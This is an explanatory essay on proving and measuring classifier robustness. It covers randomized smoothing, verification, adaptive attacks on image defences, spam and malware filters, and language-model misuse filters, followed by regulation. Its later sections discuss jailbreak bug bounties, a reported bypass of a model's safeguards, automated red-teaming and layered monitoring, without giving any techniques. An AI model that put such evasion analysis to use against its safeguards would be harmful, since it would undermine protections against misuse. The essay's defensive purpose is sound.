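To see where the formula comes from, suppose we know only that $f$ answers "dog" on 99% of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves the picture moves the whole cloud of copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the $f$ that would lose the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Since 99% of the cloud starts on the "dog" side, this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the picture. A move of 0.5, which is one standard deviation, leaves the picture 1.33 standard deviations from the boundary, and "dog" still gets 91% of the votes. Its share falls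 to one half only when the move reaches 1.16. Any other $f$ with the same starting share keeps at least as many votes, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/n}$, so 688 copies are enough for a bound of 0.99. Adding more copies then increases the radius very slowly. Even if all 100,000 agree, the certified radius is only 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, or 1.9 when that standard deviation is 0.5. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise.

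The theorem applies to the exact vote, but a deployed system estimates that vote from perhaps 100 copies and abstains when the result is too close. An attacker can make the system abstain much of the time by altering a picture so that the vote is nearly tied. The classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer is stable, so the answer can still be wrong. The guarantee is useful even to a provider who never sees the original input. If the picture that arrives has a certified radius of 1.16, every picture within that distance gets the same answer, including the original if the attacker moved it by less than 1.16.

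### What a radius covers

A Euclidean radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread over a whole picture, it allows only a small change to each pixel. A standard ImageNet input consists of about 150,000 numbers. If an attacker changes every one of them by 4/255, the limit on the public leaderboard, the change has a Euclidean length of about 6. If every number changes by the same amount, a certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers only changes of less than about a third of one brightness level. Certified accuracies and leaderboard scores therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes, and a provider can't subtract one from the other.

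*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply that a model is secure. One obvious reason is the choice of which set of perturbations to certify. Researchers certify Euclidean balls because Gaussian noise gives proofs for them, but someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can also crop it, rotate it or photograph it on a screen.

### Exact and conservative verification

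Verification tries to prove that a given network is robust as it stands, whereas smoothing changes the classifier so that its robustness can be proved. An exact verifier either finds a change within the permitted set that alters the output or proves that there is none. These networks are mostly built from units that output zero unless their input is positive. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function and the check is easy. But some units are turned on by some permitted changes and off by others, and 30 such units allow about a billion combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked beyond about 100,000 units. Networks of that size also needed special training that limited what they could learn.

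A conservative verifier is faster but may fail to certify a robust network. One common approach is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 2 and 4, one unit computes $x+1$, another computes $x$, and the score is the first minus the second. The true score is always 1. The verifier uses only the units' separate ranges, 3 to 5 and 2 to 4, so it calculates that the score lies between −1 and 3 and can't rule out a negative score.

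A refusal to certify is therefore not evidence of an attack. Smoothing draws random samples, so its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, unlike those of a correct verifier.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen a lot since 2019, mainly because newer methods use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the percentages in the second row.

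| Euclidean radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing, one noise level | 74 | 64 | 56 | 0 |

The drop to zero at 2.0 occurs because, with that noise level and number of samples, even a unanimous vote can't certify so large a radius. It doesn't mean that attacks succeed there. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to avoid this limit by choosing the noise level separately for each input. This needs care because an attacker who can change the input might also change the noise level.

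Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet pictures, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way. Certified accuracy also depends on the test pictures. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tested on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 newer photographs chosen to resemble CIFAR-10. Its plain Gaussian version was correct and certified beyond a radius of 0.3 on 39% of them, beyond 0.5 on 24% and beyond 0.7 on 12%.

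Some recent figures look much better but rest on an approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures a change by the sum of its absolute values. It reports 84% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 76% at 3.0, where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29%. It passes the noise through a linear approximation instead of sampling votes from the network. Such a figure is a bound only if the approximation error is also bounded, so a provider should check this before calling it a guarantee.

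This literature uses security data less often than photographs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector of attacks on computer networks. The detector's certified accuracy was between 59% and 82% in four settings, and it resisted 91% to 100% of attacks prepared on a different model. The paper attributes the gap to its bound, which is cautious because it is based on only 200 noisy samples per input. But attacks designed for this detector might succeed more often, which would also narrow the gap. The two sets of figures use different measures of the size of a change, so the true robustness need not lie between them.

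### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

The attacks that testers find give only a lower bound on the adversarial risk, whereas certification gives an upper bound. If testers find no attacks, either the classifier is robust or they didn't search well enough.

The history of image defences suggests that the second explanation is often right. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting manipulated images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences from a single conference owed their good results to gradients that were useless to an attacker. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen newer defences,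 most of which their inventors had already tried to test against adaptive attackers.

A defence can seem strong only because it disrupts the attack used to test it. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD, the standard attack, no direction in which to change the picture. The network still misclassifies some slightly altered pictures, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the network didn't round. A tester who runs only PGD will therefore greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

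In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence and then designs an attack for it, as the follower does in a Stackelberg model with the classifier as leader. But the tester is only one follower, with limited time and ideas, and the bound has to hold against the best follower. Cohen and colleagues cite the record of broken defences as a reason to look for proofs.

### Three hundred failed attempts

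Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get malicious inputs past a filter, and all of them fail. If each attempt had at least a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. The same arithmetic applies in randomized smoothing when the classifier gives every noisy copy of an input the same label.

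But the result applies only to attempts drawn independently from the same source as those 300. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the testers drew their attacks. They have bounded the average on the left, while a guarantee needs the maximum on the right:

$$\mathbb E_{t\sim D}\big[L(s,t)\big]\ \le\ \max_t L(s,t).$$

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to disguise a certain malicious file, and ten of them work. Testers who try 300 at random have a 74% chance of finding none of the ten. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and succeed every time. The testers' statement is still true of disguises drawn from $D$, but the attacker doesn't choose disguises that way.

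Test results on 300 sample attacks don't guarantee robustness to other attacks, because no theorem connects the sample to the rest. Smoothing avoids this problem. The defender chooses the noise distribution and draws from it, and a theorem uses the classifier's average output over that noise to limit the effect of every change within the radius.

Even the statement about averages is often too optimistic, because testers try several versions of the same idea. If the 300 attempts are 30 versions each of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the provider has only ten independent observations. If all ten ideas fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 26%.

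Testing a filter on randomly sampled inputs is useful when the people who send them don't respond to the filter. A provider who samples last week's spam can fairly estimate how the filter will perform next week if spammers keep sending the same kind of mail. That assumption can fail as soon as one of them tests a new wording.

### Malware detectors and spam filters

A guarantee over a Euclidean ball means little for a computer program, since changing one byte can break the program and adding a megabyte of unused data may not affect what it does. The best certificates for malware therefore come from the design of the detector. Attackers can't evade a monotone detector by adding features, and proving this requires no search. The proof covers any number of attempts by an attacker who knows the whole detector, but it depends on the software that extracts the features, as the case of hexadecimal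 names in PDF files showed.

Verifying a linear spam filter's robustness exactly takes a few additions. Suppose a message scores 3.0 above the threshold, and the four words that lower the score most are worth −1.2, −0.9, −0.7 and −0.5. A sender who adds three words can lower the score by at most 2.8, so the filter still blocks the message. With four words, the score falls by 3.3 and the message gets through. The certificate for three added words is correct, but nothing stops a sender from adding a fourth.

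The provider can still use the calculation on incoming mail. If a message scores below the threshold, the filter can check whether removing up to three words would raise its score above the threshold. If not, the sender didn't get the message through by adding three or fewer words. The provider can hold back messages whose scores would rise above the threshold, but this delays some legitimate mail.

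Most spam and malware filters in use have no proof of robustness. Their providers instead measure how much they catch in recent traffic. The measured miss rate is a lower bound on the miss rate under attack, provided the bad inputs in the sample are labelled correctly. They may not be: a disguised message that nobody notices, for example, counts as legitimate mail.

### Misuse filters on language models

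Companies that offer large language models use filters to block certain requests, such as those for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of which texts keep its meaning. Nobody can currently certify such a filter against every rephrasing, and adaptive attackers have defeated filters of this kind.

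A developer can instead define in words and examples what a classifier should block. The AI company Anthropic does this for its cybersecurity filter in the documents on Claude Fable 5, a model it released on June 9, 2026. It distinguishes prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, low-risk uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as fixing bugs. The high-risk group includes finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. The correct classification of a request can therefore change as other models improve, even if the request and the filter stay the same. A claim about errors on such requests needs a date as well as a version number.

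Anthropic reported at the launch that outside participants in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a technique that lets someone use the model as if its safeguards weren't there. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. If we treat successes as random events with a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one give a 95% upper confidence bound of about three per 1,000 hours. The result is therefore consistent with ten people of similar skill needing only about a week to find one. More skilled people might need less time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which is a fair summary of such evidence and doesn't state a bound.

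Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model following a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that the filter blocked as a precaution and that weaker models could also do. The bypass refuted the claim that the filter stops every request it is meant to stop, but not the claim that no universal jailbreak is known.

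Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is an average over uses of one technique, which attackers are now likely to drop or modify. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that a small bypass reaches only these. A spam filter can similarly hold back mail that is within three words of the threshold, but there is no such measure of distance between requests, so nobody can prove how far a bypass can reach.

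If an updated filter blocks everything the old one did, every attack that failed before still fails. Otherwise, the tests need repeating. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, so an earlier failure to get past the biology filter is no longer evidence about the current one.

A better search for attacks can change what can be claimed for a filter, even if the filter stays the same. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, from Anthropic, describes a comparison, run from April to September 2026, between an automated attack system and the people in Anthropic's bug bounties on the biological weapons filters. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the automated system did better in 23 of 24 tests within 48 hours. The people had therefore missed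 a good deal despite months of work.

Published figures for misuse filters also measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its first "constitutional" filters | share of tested jailbreaks that succeed | 86% without filters, 4.4% with them |
| Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* | chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds | 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon |
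| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) | cost of a reliable jailbreak | under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* | share of conversations flagged by a stronger classifier that the model also flags itself | 78%, with 1% false alarms |

The first two rows are averages over the testers' attacks, and an attacker who keeps trying can expect to succeed more often than the rate for a single attempt. The cost of a jailbreak is closer to what matters to a strategic attacker, who attacks only if the gain exceeds the cost. But the cost that testers find is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, so "held" means only that the testers found no reliable way through. In the last row, a conversation that evades both classifiers doesn't count as a miss.

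Zhang and colleagues describe a check that runs after the model has answered, so it can't prevent an attacker's first success. It can limit repeat attempts if the company acts on the flags. With a 1% false alarm rate, most of the conversations it flags are harmless when misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones, and the check flags about 78 of those along with about 10,000 harmless ones. It therefore also assigns each conversation a priority for human review, and it caught 94% of the high-priority ones.

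OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise describes several layers, including trained refusals, blocking and monitoring. If each of three layers has a proven bound of 5% on its adversarial risk, the three together miss at most 5% of attacks. Without further knowledge, nobody can guarantee a lower rate, such as the 0.01% or so that comes from multiplying the three rates, because an attacker looks for an input that passes all three layers, and the layers may share a weakness.

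How robust a classifier needs to be depends on what it protects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, and can never be exactly zero. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The game gives a reason for raising the standard, since a more capable model makes a successful attack more valuable, and the effort that used to deter attackers may no longer do so.

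### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance and sets no maximum error rate. It names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences against evasion that have held up best, and it discusses how they reduce accuracy and increase computing time. It also warns that stronger attacks have broken many published defences, so anyone who proposes a new one should test it against attackers who adapt. A provider can use the taxonomy's categories of attacker goals, capabilities and knowledge to write a threat model.

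Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't specify a perturbation set, a number of attack attempts or a required bound, so a provider could try to comply with tests, certificates or both.

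The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. An ordinary spam filter is usually not high-risk. Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. This testing produces a record of attacks but no robustness bound.

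### A claim with its conditions

Providers can sometimes get a real bound by choosing the features and the permitted changes carefully. For example, an app store could use a monotone detector that looks only at the permissions an Android app requests, such as permission to read text messages. Requesting more permissions then never lowers an app's score, and rewriting anything else doesn't affect it. Developers can also drop permissions, but the operating system then blocks any function that needs them.

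For each malicious app, the worst permitted version is therefore the one that requests only what its harmful function needs. Testers can create this version directly, so they don't have to search for attacks. Suppose they do this for 3,000 malicious apps and the detector misses 60, or 2%. Allowing for chance in the choice of apps, the store can be 95% confident that the true share is at most 2.5%. This confidence doesn't cover mistakes about Android or about which permissions an app needs. The bound is also a share of apps, so a developer who has many different malicious apps may own one that always gets through. And since blocking everything would give a perfect score, the store should state the false alarms too. The full claim could read as follows:

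> Version 4.2 of the detector, at its current threshold, misses at most 2.5% of malicious apps of the kind that our analysts identified among submissions from September to November 2026. We have 95% confidence in this figure, based on a random sample of 3,000 such apps. It holds even if developers know every detail of the detector, resubmit each app any number of times, and rewrite it in any way that preserves its harmful function. They can add content and remove permissions that the function doesn't need, but Android blocks the function if they remove one that it does need. At this threshold, the detector sends 15% of legitimate apps to a human reviewer. We withdraw the claim if we change the detector, if an Android update changes which permissions a function needs, if anyone finds an app that does the same harm without those permissions, or if our monthly sample shows that the mix of malicious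 apps has changed.
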